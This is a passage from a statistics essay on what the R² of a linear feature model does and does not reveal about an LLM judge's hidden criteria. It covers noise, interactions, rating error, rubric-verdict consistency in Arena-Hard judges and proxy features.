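If the new arguments are more alike in every respect, R² falls to 0.14, but dividing by reliability still gives 0.50. If they are more alike only in the listed features, dividing by reliability does not correct for the similarity. The linear model's typical error is still 1.7 points, the same as for the original arguments, but the share of stable variance explained falls to 0.20. This drop can make it seem that the judge has acquired hidden criteria.

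Zhu demonstrated how strong the effect can be in a simulation that used a different statistic. A simulated judge decided whether each of 210 short answers contained each of ten points on a checklist, and got 4.72% of these decisions wrong, the same error rate Claude Haiku 4.5 had on real answers. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a reliability coefficient that measures how consistently the ten points rank the answers. At this error rate, KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing a point, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10% to 90% across answers. At the latter spread, the widest in the simulation, raising the error rate from zero to 5% lowered KR-20 by only 0.04.

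KR-20, though neither an R² nor a measure of agreement between runs, also rises with the variance between items, so it can't describe the judge alone. Zhu recommends calculating it for an error-free scorer on the same answers as a comparison. On the real answers, KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

An analyst can make a similar comparison for R² by imagining a judge that applies the linear model exactly, plus the measured amount of noise. On the original arguments, this judge would give an R² of 1.2/2.8 = 0.43, well above the actual 0.30. On the experienced debaters' arguments, it would give 0.3/1.9 = 0.16, so the actual R² of 0.14, though low, is close to what a judge with no hidden criteria would give.

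*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and a low value as a sign that a language model is not capable of judging. Zhu objects that reliability depends on the samples the model happened to score. A fixed threshold for R² would have the same problem.

Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A single score typically varied by only 0.6 points between runs, but the responses differed so little that this noise made up 45% of the variance. If the same noise were added to the running example's stable variance of 2.4, it would make up only 13% of the total, for a reliability of 0.87. Anand found the same pattern with chatbots. In a comparison of only ten leading models, instead of a mixture of old and new ones, differences between the systems accounted for 1.9% to 4.2%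 of the variance in scores on three of four sets of questions.

An analyst could raise R² by adding some terrible arguments and some excellent ones. This is legitimate if the judge will score such a mixture in use. But if a hiring tool scores only shortlisted applicants, an R² from the whole applicant pool will make its decisions look more predictable than they are. The analyst should measure R² on shortlisted applicants and report it with the variance of their scores and the typical error in points.

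## Obvious features used in non-linear ways or measured badly

In the running example, noise in the judgments accounts for 40% of the variance and the linear model for 30%. The remaining 30% is stable, so something about the arguments produces it. It could still come from the features on the analyst's list, if the language model combines them in a way that a weighted sum can't represent or if the second language model rated them badly.

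### Two features that defeat a weighted sum

Suppose two judges respond to only two features of an argument, strong evidence and cautious wording. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and all four combinations are equally common. The first judge gives a 1 only to arguments with both features. The second rewards wording that fits the evidence, so it gives a 1 only to arguments with exactly one feature, which are confident arguments with strong evidence and cautious arguments with weak evidence.

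| Strong evidence | Cautious wording | Judge that requires both | Best linear prediction | Judge that requires exactly one | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the features are independent, the best weight for each is the difference between the average judgment with it and without it. For the demanding judge, the average is 1/2 with strong evidence and 0 without, so the weight is 1/2, and cautious wording gets the same weight. The constant has to be −1/4 for the predictions to average 1/4, as the judgments do. Every prediction is then off by 1/4, which makes the average squared residual 1/16. The variance of the judgments is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so

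R² = 1 − (1/16) / (3/16) = 2/3

For the other judge, the average judgment is 1/2 whether or not the evidence is strong, and 1/2 whether or not the wording is cautious. Both weights are therefore zero, and the linear model predicts 1/2 for everything. Its R² is 0, even though these two obvious features fully determine the judgments.

R² falls quickly as a judge requires more features. With k such features it is k/(2ᵏ − 1), which gives 0.43 for three features and 0.16 for five. If a judge passes only arguments that meet five ordinary criteria, a linear model would therefore leave 84% of the variance unexplained, even though the judge's whole rule is short.

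R² also depends on how common the features are. If two independent features each appear in a proportion p of the arguments, the R² for the judge that requires both is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.95 when 90% of arguments have each feature and 0.18 when 10% do.

### Thresholds and diminishing returns

A single feature can also have a non-linear effect. In this table, a judge's response depends only on an evidence rating from 1 to 5, and all five ratings are equally common.

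| Effect of the evidence rating on the judgment | R² of the best linear model |
|---|---|
| Each step adds less than the one before (square root of the rating) | 0.99 |
| Each step up to 3 adds one point, and further steps add nothing | 0.78 |
| The argument passes at 4 or 5 and fails otherwise | 0.75 |
| The argument passes only at 5 | 0.50 |
| The judgment is highest at 3 and falls off by the squared distance from 3 | 0 |

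Gentle diminishing returns barely lower the R², while a sharp threshold can halve it. The last row would apply to a feature like length if a judge dislikes both very short and very long arguments. Recoding length as its squared distance from the preferred length would solve this, as with the doctor's temperature readings, but recoding only helps if someone has thought of the curve.

### Fitting a flexible model to the same features

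The analyst can look for curves and interactions without guessing them in advance by fitting a flexible model to the same features and comparing its out-of-sample R² with the linear model's. *Boosted trees* are a common choice. A decision tree sorts items with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is evidence above 3?" and then "Is politeness above 2?", and predicts the average judgment in each final group. Boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each new one to the residuals of the earlier ones. A tree can represent an interaction because it can split on politeness only among items with high evidence.

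*Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) uses boosted trees this way to check linear models that predict applicants' SAT scores from their essays. As an example of what a linear model could miss, it gives two essay topics, overcoming adversity and international travel, which might each be associated with higher scores alone but with lower scores together.

In the running example, the boosted trees reach an out-of-sample R² of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the LASSO. Both models use the same arguments, ratings and folds, so the extra 0.06 is variance that the listed features predict non-linearly. Another 24% of the variance is stable but still unexplained. The analyst can divide the 0.06 by refitting with trees that split only once each. These trees can represent curves but not interactions, so any part of the 0.06 they don't recover is probably due to interactions.

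Part of the gain may come from the rater instead of the judge. If the second language model gives a 4 to almost every decent argument and a 5 only to exceptional ones, the step from 4 to 5 represents a large difference in quality. The trees would then find a curve even if the judge responds linearly to evidence.

If the trees had also scored 0.30, the analyst could not conclude that the judge is linear, because flexible models have more to estimate. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) used simulated patient data to compare the data needs of random forests, neural networks and support vector machines with those of logistic regression.

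Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a regression with a term for each feature and each pair has 210 weights. If the best possible weights would give an R² of 0.45, a regression fitted to 1,000 arguments would be expected to reach only about 0.30 on new ones, by the formula for estimation error in the section on building linear models. (This is approximate, because the formula assumes normally distributed features, and products of features are not normally distributed.) The comparison would then miss interactions that account for a substantial part of the variance. Boosted trees and the LASSO lose less accuracy to useless terms than ordinary regression does, but with 100 arguments they could also easily miss an effect of this size.

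Trees can also miss a pattern that depends on two features together, because they choose one question at a time by how much it improves the predictions. If a judge requires exactly one of two features, a question about either feature helps only after a question about the other. With a lot of data, the trees may still find the pattern by luck. An analyst who suspects that one feature reverses the effect of another should add the product of the two features and test it directly.

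### How much interactions matter in language models

When language models choose between short lists of attributes, interactions seem to matter little. Freedman and Toni compared their logistic regression with two more flexible models of the same choices. One gave each attribute separate weights for a one-step and a two-step advantage, so the attribute's effect could be non-linear. The other was a lookup table of how often the language model had chosen the first option for each exact combination of advantages.

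| Model of the choices | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear | 80.39% |
| Curves allowed | 80.45% |
| Lookup by exact combination | 80.56% |

The lookup is a weak test of interactions, however. With 464 possible combinations and 400 training problems, each shown in both orders, a combination came up in fewer than two problems on average. Where data were scarce, the lookup relied on the predictions of the model with curves. The language models also chose inconsistently, so no model of their choices could gain more than a few percentage points.

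A linear model can still have a high R² when effects depart further from addition. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how cues such as race and gender shift the behaviour of three language models, separately and in pairs. Two cues together produced only about two thirds of the sum of their separate effects. A linear model would still reach an R² of 0.89 for two independent cues that combine this way, if they have equal effects and are each present half the time. An interaction large enough to matter in an individual case may therefore be only a small part of why an R² is low.

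Non-linear models show a similarly small gain over linear ones in predicting human ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. Boosted trees were right 0.76 percentage points more often than a linear model with the same inputs, and both were right about two thirds of the time.

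The strongest evidence for interactions comes from work on parts of a text. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, explain a model's output for one input at a time:

1. Hide a random selection of the input's words, sentences or image patches and record the model's output. Repeat this with many different selections.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from which parts are visible.
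3. Extract from the trees the individual parts and combinations of parts that matter most.
4. Test the result on 1,000 new selections, using R² as the measure of faithfulness.

This method reconstructed the outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that add up a separate effect for each part. The LASSO stopped improving as the number of selections grew, while the trees kept improving, so a shortage of data does not explain the gap.

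An analyst with 20 rated features would not necessarily gain 20% by switching to boosted trees. In a film review, "not" and "good" interact strongly, because "not" reverses the effect of "good". But a rater who reads "not good" and scores the review's enthusiasm has already taken the interaction into account, so a linear model of the enthusiasm ratings might fit well. The experiments also differ from grading. One of the four data sets pairs images with captions, and the two that use Llama models measure how well the model can still predict its original answer, not a score it gives to a text.

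Butler and colleagues checked 20 examples each from film reviews and image captions to see whether the smaller combinations inside an important combination were also important, and over 80% were. Trees handle this structure well because they can find the effect of one part first and then build the interaction on top of it. If content features behave the same way, which nobody has shown here, the reversal that trees tend to miss would be rare.

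### Errors in the feature ratings

So far the ratings themselves have been correct. Now suppose a judge scores arguments only by their evidence, in a straight line and with no noise, but the analyst's evidence ratings have a reliability of 0.7. Write each rating as x = t + u, where t is the true strength of the evidence and u is a random error. The judgment y rises and falls exactly with t, so

R² = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(u)) = 0.7

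The missing 30% comes from errors in the ratings, so correcting for the reliability of the judgments does not recover it. If both the judgments and the ratings are noisy, the limits multiply. With a reliability of 0.6 for the judgments and 0.7 for the ratings, this linear model could reach an R² of at most 0.42.

Random error in a single predictor also shrinks its weight. The weight is multiplied by the ratio of variances above, which *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) calls the *attenuation factor*. If the ratio is 0.7, a true weight of 1 becomes 0.7.

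Measurement error affects interactions more than single features, because the product of two features contains the errors of both. If the features are independent and measured from their means, the reliability of their product is the product of their reliabilities, so two features with reliabilities of 0.7 give 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A squared term has the same reliability of 0.49 if the feature and its error are normally distributed.

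The analyst in the running example has not yet checked the 20 sets of ratings. If each has a reliability of 0.7, the errors are random and the features are uncorrelated, perfect ratings would change the picture like this:

| Share of the variance in judgments | With the actual ratings | With perfect ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear effects of listed features | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.7 = 0.43 |
| Non-linear effects of listed features | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.49 = 0.12 |
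| Other stable variance | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Noise in the judgments | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Almost all of the stable variance would then come from features already on the list. Real features are correlated and can partly substitute for one another, so the correction would probably be smaller. But a reliability of 0.7 is not unusually low, and here it makes a search for hidden features look premature.

A rater who scores every text one point too high leaves the slope unchanged, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates with simulated data. However, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that language models' rating errors often depend on the text, and that the resulting bias can go in any direction and even reverse a weight's sign. For instance, if a rater mistook a confident tone for evidence, evidence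 would seem to influence a judge that responds only to tone. Errors can also raise R² if the rater and the judge share a mistaken impression.

### Credit that moves to correlated features

Errors in measuring one feature also distort the weights of others. Suppose the same judge responds only to evidence, but the analyst adds length as a feature. A computer counts length without error, and length has a correlation of 0.6 with the true strength of the evidence. All variables are on a common scale.

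| Reliability of the evidence ratings | Weight of evidence | Weight of length | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

The judge ignores length in every row. Length gets a weight because it carries information about the evidence that the poor ratings have lost.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and drownings in swimming pools. The correlation between sales and drownings was 0.49, and it vanished when they controlled for the recorded temperature. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, a correlation of 0.33 remained. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to have their own effect on drownings.

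More data makes this mistake more likely, because a larger sample makes the leftover correlation statistically significant without making the ratings more reliable. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false findings were most common when reliability was moderate, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. Ratings that are almost pure noise produce fewer false findings because the noise weakens every association that depends on those ratings.

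Badly measured obvious features are especially likely to mislead an analyst who is looking for non-obvious ones. Suppose the rate of semicolons predicts the judge's scores even after controlling for rated clarity. Careful writers may use more semicolons, so the semicolon count may reflect clarity that the rater missed rather than a preference for semicolons. An analyst who keeps adding strange features until one becomes significant will eventually find a result like this, and with thousands of texts it may not take long.

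### An interaction hidden by noisy ratings

Language models' judgments of *generics*, statements about a kind such as "Ducks lay eggs", are a real example. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models rate how acceptable such statements are, from −3 to +3. Each model also rated two features. For "Ducks lay eggs", *prevalence* is how likely a duck is to lay eggs, from 0 to 100, and *cue validity* is how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck, from −3 to +3.

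An earlier study of human ratings had found an interaction between the two:

acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04 × prevalence + 1.16 × cue validity − 0.01 × prevalence × cue validity

One more point of cue validity adds 1.06 to a statement's acceptability when prevalence is 10, but only 0.26 when prevalence is 90. For example, people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do, because carrying malaria is so distinctive of mosquitoes.

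Abassy and colleagues looked for the same interaction in 582 naturally occurring statements. When they used each model's own single ratings of prevalence and cue validity, none of the six smaller models (7 to 9 billion parameters) showed a statistically significant interaction. When they used ratings averaged over the six models instead, the interaction became stronger in five of the six and significant in three. In Qwen3-8B, for example, its standardised weight went from −0.02 to −0.10. Averaging made little difference for the larger models, most of which had already shown the interaction.

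The likely explanation is that the smaller models' acceptability judgments reflect the interaction, but their answers to the questions about prevalence and cue validity are too noisy to reveal it. Averaging also replaces a model's peculiar beliefs about ducks with the group's, which are closer to people's, so it may have done more than remove noise.

The upper limit of the rating scale may produce some of the interaction. A statement already rated near +3 has little room to gain from higher cue validity, even if the underlying effects of the two features are additive. When Abassy and colleagues accounted for this ceiling in an analysis of each model's ratings, the interaction was significant in only one of the twelve models, compared with four before. They do not report the same check for the averaged ratings.

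The study also shows that a null result from few items is weak evidence against an interaction. On 64 statements from the human research, the interaction was about as strong as on the larger set of 582, but it was significant for few models. Adding it to the regression on the 64 statements lowered the out-of-sample R² for eleven of the twelve models. Even on the larger set, adding it improved the R² for only three models, by at most 0.02.

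Interactions were therefore not the main reason for the poor fit. The feature list had left out an obvious feature, whether each statement was factually accurate. The models' ratings of accuracy had the largest weight in almost every model, and adding them often doubled the explained variance on the larger set.

### Measuring a different attribute from the one the judge uses

A feature score can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a computer can count citations without error, but a judge's rating may depend on whether the sources support the claim.

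For the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues computed seven measures from the text, each designed to match an attribute that people had rated. Only two were clearly associated with their intended attribute once the other measures were held constant. The measure for "factual and informative", the number of numerals and capitalised words per 100 words, was almost unrelated to how factual people found a response. Length predicted this better, although it was not intended to measure factuality.

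The choice of measure changed the conclusion about what people value. When people said that an attribute mattered more to them, their ratings did not depend more on its text measure. They did give higher ratings to responses from chatbots that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. An analyst with only the text measures might have concluded that people's stated priorities were unrelated to their ratings. The comparison somewhat favors the perceived attributes, because averaging over many participants makes them more reliable, but the weak match between the text measures and perception is still a problem.

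An obvious feature can also be measured badly when the judge is a language model. Suppose the language model rewards arguments whose evidence bears directly on the claim, while the analyst's definition of "evidence strength" gives a high score to any argument that cites a reputable source. The linear model will miss part of the effect of evidence, and the residuals will seem to come from a feature that is not on the list, although a better definition of evidence strength would capture them.

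Averaging several raters' scores for each feature reduces random error, just as averaging several runs does for the judgments. If the errors are independent, averaging three ratings raises reliability from 0.7 to 0.88, and averaging six raises it from 0.4 to 0.80. Asking the same language model three times is less useful because it repeats its misunderstandings. Different language models may share some misunderstandings, so the analyst should have people rate at least a sample of the texts without seeing the judge's scores.

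If collecting more ratings is too expensive, the analyst can estimate how rating errors affected the weights. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), an analysis of answers in research interviews, does this for features rated by language models. It adds more random noise to the ratings, in amounts based on how well the raters agree, and uses the resulting changes in the weights to extrapolate back to their values without noise. After this correction, some features were no longer statistically significant, but relevance to the research question remained by far the strongest predictor. The correction doesn't raise the out-of-sample R², because the analyst still has to predict from noisy ratings.

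An easier check is to compare the items on which raters agree with those on which they don't. Abassy and colleagues did this for 150 statements that place one kind in another, such as "Joshua trees are desert plants". For Qwen2.5-72B, the correlation between prevalence and acceptability was 0.84 on the half where the models agreed most about prevalence, and 0.38 on the other half. Prevalence may also vary more among the items in the first half, which would by itself raise the correlation.

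Better definitions can reduce the errors that remain after averaging. The analyst could split "evidence strength" into whether the argument cites a source, whether the source is reliable and whether it supports the claim, and have raters score each separately. If the new ratings raise the out-of-sample R² without merely restating the judgment, the old definition obscured something that the judge responds to.

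## AI judges whose verdicts do not follow from their own rubric scores

An analyst can avoid many disputes about how to measure features by having the judge rate them. Many benchmarks already do this. Their prompts include a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and the judge scores an answer on each criterion before giving an overall verdict. If the verdict follows from the criteria, a formula based on those scores should predict it well.

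In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges' verdicts follow from their own rubric scores. For one judge, a formula based on those scores left about 90% of the variance in verdicts unexplained. A follow-up paper treated the unexplained variance as hidden bias, a published example of inferring bias from a low R².

### Schematic adherence

The benchmark was Arena-Hard Auto, which ranks chatbots by their answers to 500 difficult questions from users. For each question, the judge compares a chatbot's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, such as GPT-4, on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In a single reply, the judge gives each criterion one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", considers how much each criterion should count for this question, and then gives its overall verdict on the same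 scale.

With f₁ to f₅ for the criterion scores, o for the verdict and ε for the residual, the two formulas are

linear: o = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼfⱼ + ε

polynomial: o = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼfⱼ + Σⱼ βⱼⱼfⱼ² + Σⱼ<ₗ βⱼₗfⱼfₗ + ε

The polynomial adds five squares and ten products, so it can represent simple curves and interactions between two criteria. Feuer and colleagues call the higher of the two R² values *schematic adherence*.

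| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

These are all old models by now, and DeepSeek-R1-32B is a small one trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

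Feuer and colleagues fit the formulas to every judgment and describe no held-out set, so the R² values are in-sample and, if anything, too high. This hardly matters here. One of their datasets has 5,500 verdicts, from eleven chatbots answering 500 questions each, and adding 20 terms unrelated to the verdicts would produce an R² of only about 0.004.

### From unexplained variance to a bias measure

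The follow-up, by Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, converts schematic adherence into a "sensitivity":

S = √(1 − R²)

S is the square root of the unexplained fraction of the variance, 1 − R², which equals the standard deviation of the residuals divided by that of the verdicts. The paper instead describes S as "the fraction of judgment variance attributable to factors outside the explicit rubric". For GPT-4o-mini, the unexplained share is 26% and S is 0.51, so anyone who reads S as a share of variance will think the unexplained share is about twice as large as it is. For an R² of 0.10, the two figures are 90% and 0.95.

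S also doesn't fit the follow-up's own definition of sensitivity, which is how much the scores typically change when someone alters the input in a way that shouldn't matter. Feuer and colleagues measure sensitivity to formatting this way, by having a language model write variants of the answers with nearly the same meaning. To calculate S, they leave the input unchanged and only fit a regression to the original judgments.

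They then use S, usually combined with other sensitivities, to adjust the judge's scores. The aim is a guarantee that a bias of the measured size will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen tolerance τ. The procedure multiplies each score's distance from a common centre by a factor α and adds random noise. If δ is the permitted probability of failure, α has to satisfy

α × S × √(2/δ) < τ

With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, an S of 0.51 on its own requires an α below 0.07, so differences between scores shrink to less than 7% of their original size. As S rises, the shrinkage increases and the formula permits less noise. With 500 questions, the noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.014 points.

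The adjusted scores have a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, which Feuer and colleagues present as retained signal. But shrinking all scores by the same factor never changes their order, so if a hidden preference distorted the original ranking, it would also distort the adjusted one, apart from the effect of the noise.

### Noise, unread replies and coarse labels

Unlike in the running example, run-to-run noise lowers R² here only if it enters between the criterion scores and the verdict. Suppose a judge's correctness scores vary between runs, but it always bases its verdict on the correctness scores it has just given. Its verdicts also vary, but the criterion scores predict them perfectly because both come from the same reply. Dividing R² by the reliability of the verdicts would therefore overcorrect.

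An analyst could measure that noise by giving the judge its own reply up to the last criterion score and having it complete the rest many times. The follow-up instead repeats the whole judgment five times and includes the resulting variance in its sensitivities. It doesn't report how much of the gap between scores and verdicts is noise. That share may depend heavily on the settings, since Sunkavalli found that sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge.

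When Feuer and colleagues turned the verdicts into a ranking of chatbots, the linear formula explained 99.8% of the variance and the polynomial explained all of it. They conclude that the ranking method hides the judges' incoherence. If they fitted the polynomial to a single ranking, its perfect fit is uninformative, because it has more weights (21) than the ranking has chatbots (about a dozen).

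The linear result could come from averaging, because each chatbot's rank depends on 500 verdicts, and deviations that differ randomly from question to question mostly cancel out. A bias towards one chatbot's style would remain, so the 99.8% is some evidence that the residuals contain little such bias. However, the chatbots differed so much in quality that a moderate bias might not show.

Unread replies can also leave variance unexplained. When the program could not extract a score from a reply, it recorded "no preference". For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, this happened in 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the set of answers. If the program read every verdict but missed the criterion scores in 17% of replies, R² could not exceed about 0.83, even if the judge followed the rubric perfectly. Failures at that rate are far too rare to explain an R² of 0.10. For QwQ-32B without reasoning,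 the failure rate varied between 0.8% and 5.2% across sets, while the unexplained share stayed at about 60%.

Rounding verdicts to five labels can also leave variance unexplained. Suppose a judge forms an exact impression on each criterion, averages the five impressions and rounds the result to the nearest label. If the averages have a standard deviation of one label, a formula using the exact impressions would reach an R² of 0.91. If the standard deviation is a quarter of a label, the formula would reach only 0.26, even though the judge is following the rubric. In the second case, about 95% of the verdicts would be ties, so counting the labels would reveal the problem. The prompt does encourage ties, with an instruction to choose one when in doubt.

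The answers varied, with one set coming from models that ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to a version of GPT-4. All four judges scored this set, so the answers can't explain why the judges' R² values differ so much. Zhu makes the same point about another statistic that the 2025 paper compares across judges.

### Weights that change with the question

The prompt requires the judge to decide how much each criterion matters "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge following this instruction might rely on correctness for a programming question and on style for a poem. But the formulas use the same weights for every question, so the effect of these changes in weighting is counted as unexplained variance.

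In an extreme case, the judge bases each verdict on a single criterion and uses each of the five criteria for a fifth of the questions. If every pair of criterion scores has the same correlation ρ, a linear model of the verdicts has an R² of (1 + 4ρ)/5.

| Correlation between criterion scores | R² of the fixed-weight formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.93 | 0.94 |

Adding squares and products wouldn't help, because they contain no information about the type of question. Feuer and colleagues define a version with separate weights for clusters of similar questions, but schematic adherence uses a single set of weights.

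Changes in how a judge weights the criteria can explain little of the variance if the criterion scores are very similar. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, and conclude that the judges barely distinguish between them. If these correlations compare scores for individual answers, changes in the weights can explain only about 6% of the variance. If they compare rankings of whole chatbots, the scores for individual answers could be much less similar, and changes in the weights could explain much more.

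When criterion scores barely differ from one another, it is hard to tell which criterion should get the weight. This does not lower R², because the prediction is almost the same whichever one gets it. A high correlation would make DeepSeek-R1-32B's result stranger, because five scores would move together while the verdict in the same reply had little to do with them. Before looking for a hidden preference, an analyst should read some of those replies and check that the program recorded the verdicts correctly.

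### Rules that the polynomial misses

The polynomial can't represent a rule that depends on three or more criteria at once. To illustrate what following a rubric could mean, Feuer and colleagues describe a judge that prefers answer A exactly when A is better on all five criteria. If the criteria are independent and A is better on each of them half the time, this is the same as the earlier judge that requires five features, for which the linear R² is 0.16. The polynomial reaches 0.48, so a judge that follows this rule perfectly would still leave 52% of the variance unexplained by the paper's own measure, about as much as QwQ-32B did with reasoning.

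The real judges probably did not use a rule like this, because the polynomial raised R² by only 0.02 to 0.04 for them, compared with 0.32 for the imagined judge. Rules with sharp thresholds or reversals between three criteria remain possible, but the results give no evidence of them.

### Newer judges

Cao and colleagues made the closest newer measurement. Their formulas predicted about 82% of verdicts from the judges' own attribute comparisons. Under the same normality assumption as before, this corresponds to an R² of about 0.71, close to GPT-4o-mini's 0.74. Even for Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, the formula predicted 77% of verdicts, or an R² of about 0.57. The fitted weights were also stable, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 for each judge when estimated on separate halves of the data.

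Differences between the designs could raise or lower the fit. Having 87 attributes instead of five criteria should improve it, but using separate queries could lower it because the verdict could not simply repeat scores from the same reply. Cao and colleagues note that their formula can't capture, for example, weights that depend on the question.

Newer judges also seem to separate criteria better. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, the average correlation between two criterion scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges, compared with 0.64 for human scores. Some correlation is expected because good writers tend to do well on several criteria. But the judges' scores were more correlated than the essays' quality seemed to justify, and asking about each criterion separately roughly halved this excess.

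*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) finds that two LLM judges distinguish four criteria for summaries about as much as experts do. It measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, which calculates the agreement between scores on two criteria as if they came from two raters. Alpha can be low just because a judge scores fluency higher than consistency on every summary, so a low alpha may overstate how independently the scores vary.

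None of these studies repeats the regression of a judge's verdict on the criterion scores it gave in the same reply. The R² of 0.10 therefore describes one small, old model under one prompt, and is weak evidence about current judges.

### Inconsistency or hidden features

The case for schematic adherence rests on the judge having written both the criterion scores and the verdict, in the same reply. A mismatch between them therefore can't come from a second rater misreading the answers or an analyst omitting a criterion. The judge's instructions were also to use only these criteria and not to favour longer answers, and benchmark users assume its verdicts reflect the rubric. If the verdicts don't follow from the scores, the judge has failed to apply the stated scheme, whether the cause is noise, coarse labels or a hidden preference.

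This argument resolves most of the objections above. Noise between a judge's scores and its verdict is a defect that users of the benchmark have reason to care about. The argument doesn't resolve the objection about weights, because a judge that weights the scores differently for different questions is following its prompt. It also doesn't cover replies that the program failed to read.

The share of verdicts that no set of positive weights could justify would measure inconsistency with the rubric directly. A verdict for answer B belongs in this group if answer A scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The R² values can't provide that share, but they make inconsistency likely, at least for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Its R² was 0.10, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.74 with the same instructions. Unread replies and changing weights would have to be extreme to lower a consistent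 judge's R² to 0.10.

The evidence therefore still supports the claim that some of these judges were inconsistent with their rubric, although the size of the inconsistency is uncertain. It does not support the follow-up's claim that the gap between scores and verdicts comes from factors outside the rubric. To support that claim, Feuer and colleagues would have to show that the gap recurs when the criterion scores stay the same, and that changing something outside the rubric changes the verdict. Even then, the factor could be an obvious one, such as the length of an answer or its position in the prompt.

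S can also miss a hidden preference entirely. Suppose a judge gives answers higher scores on all five criteria when they contain bulleted lists. Its verdicts follow from those scores, so R² is 1 and S is 0, however strong the preference is.

Experiments that change the input don't have this weakness. When Kim and colleagues reversed the rating scale, for example, they knew the reversal had caused any change in the scores beyond ordinary noise. The follow-up's test changes the formatting of the answers and measures how the judge's scores change. Unlike the regression, it can provide evidence that a judge relies on something outside the rubric.

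## Why a good fit does not show which features the model uses

The judge that rewarded bulleted lists had an R² of 1 despite its hidden preference. A high R² can also mislead when the judge uses none of the listed features.

Suppose a judge's scores are an exact linear function of an argument's length and depend on nothing else. The analyst hasn't thought of length and uses a single feature, how detailed the argument is. Detailed arguments tend to be long, and in this collection the two have a correlation of 0.8. With one feature, R² is the squared correlation between that feature and the judgments, so here it is 0.8² = 0.64. This is more than twice the running example's 0.30, even though the judge never used detail.

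Length is responsible for all of the variance. Detail explains 64% of it because detail predicts that share of the variation in length, and the remaining 36% is variation in length that detail doesn't predict. A report could easily attribute that 36% to something hidden.

Length is an obvious feature, but the arithmetic would be the same for a judge that responded only to the number of commas per sentence. The effect of a non-obvious feature can therefore be part of the explained variance as well as the unexplained variance. Adding features to the list makes that effect harder to detect. Suppose each listed feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the comma rate, and the listed features are related to one another only through it.

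| Listed features, none of which the judge uses | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.87 |

Each feature acts as a noisy measurement of the comma rate, and the weighted sum averages out much of the noise. An analyst who got 0.87 from 20 sensible features would probably not look for another explanation.

A high R² does rule out a large contribution from any unlisted feature that varies independently of the listed ones. Such a feature can account for at most 1 − R² of the variance, or 13% in the last row. This limit doesn't apply to the comma rate, because it doesn't vary independently of the listed features.

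In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deliberately made length a proxy for positive tone. They took a classifier that rates how positive a film review is, which should respond to tone and not to length, and selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The gap in average score between long and short reviews grew, although the classifier never changed. When they estimated the effect of length by rewriting the reviews (a method described in the next section), the estimate stayed close to zero.

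Reber and colleagues also compared the two methods on several leading reward models, which are language models that score chatbot responses for use in training. Comparing averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting did. They suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages.

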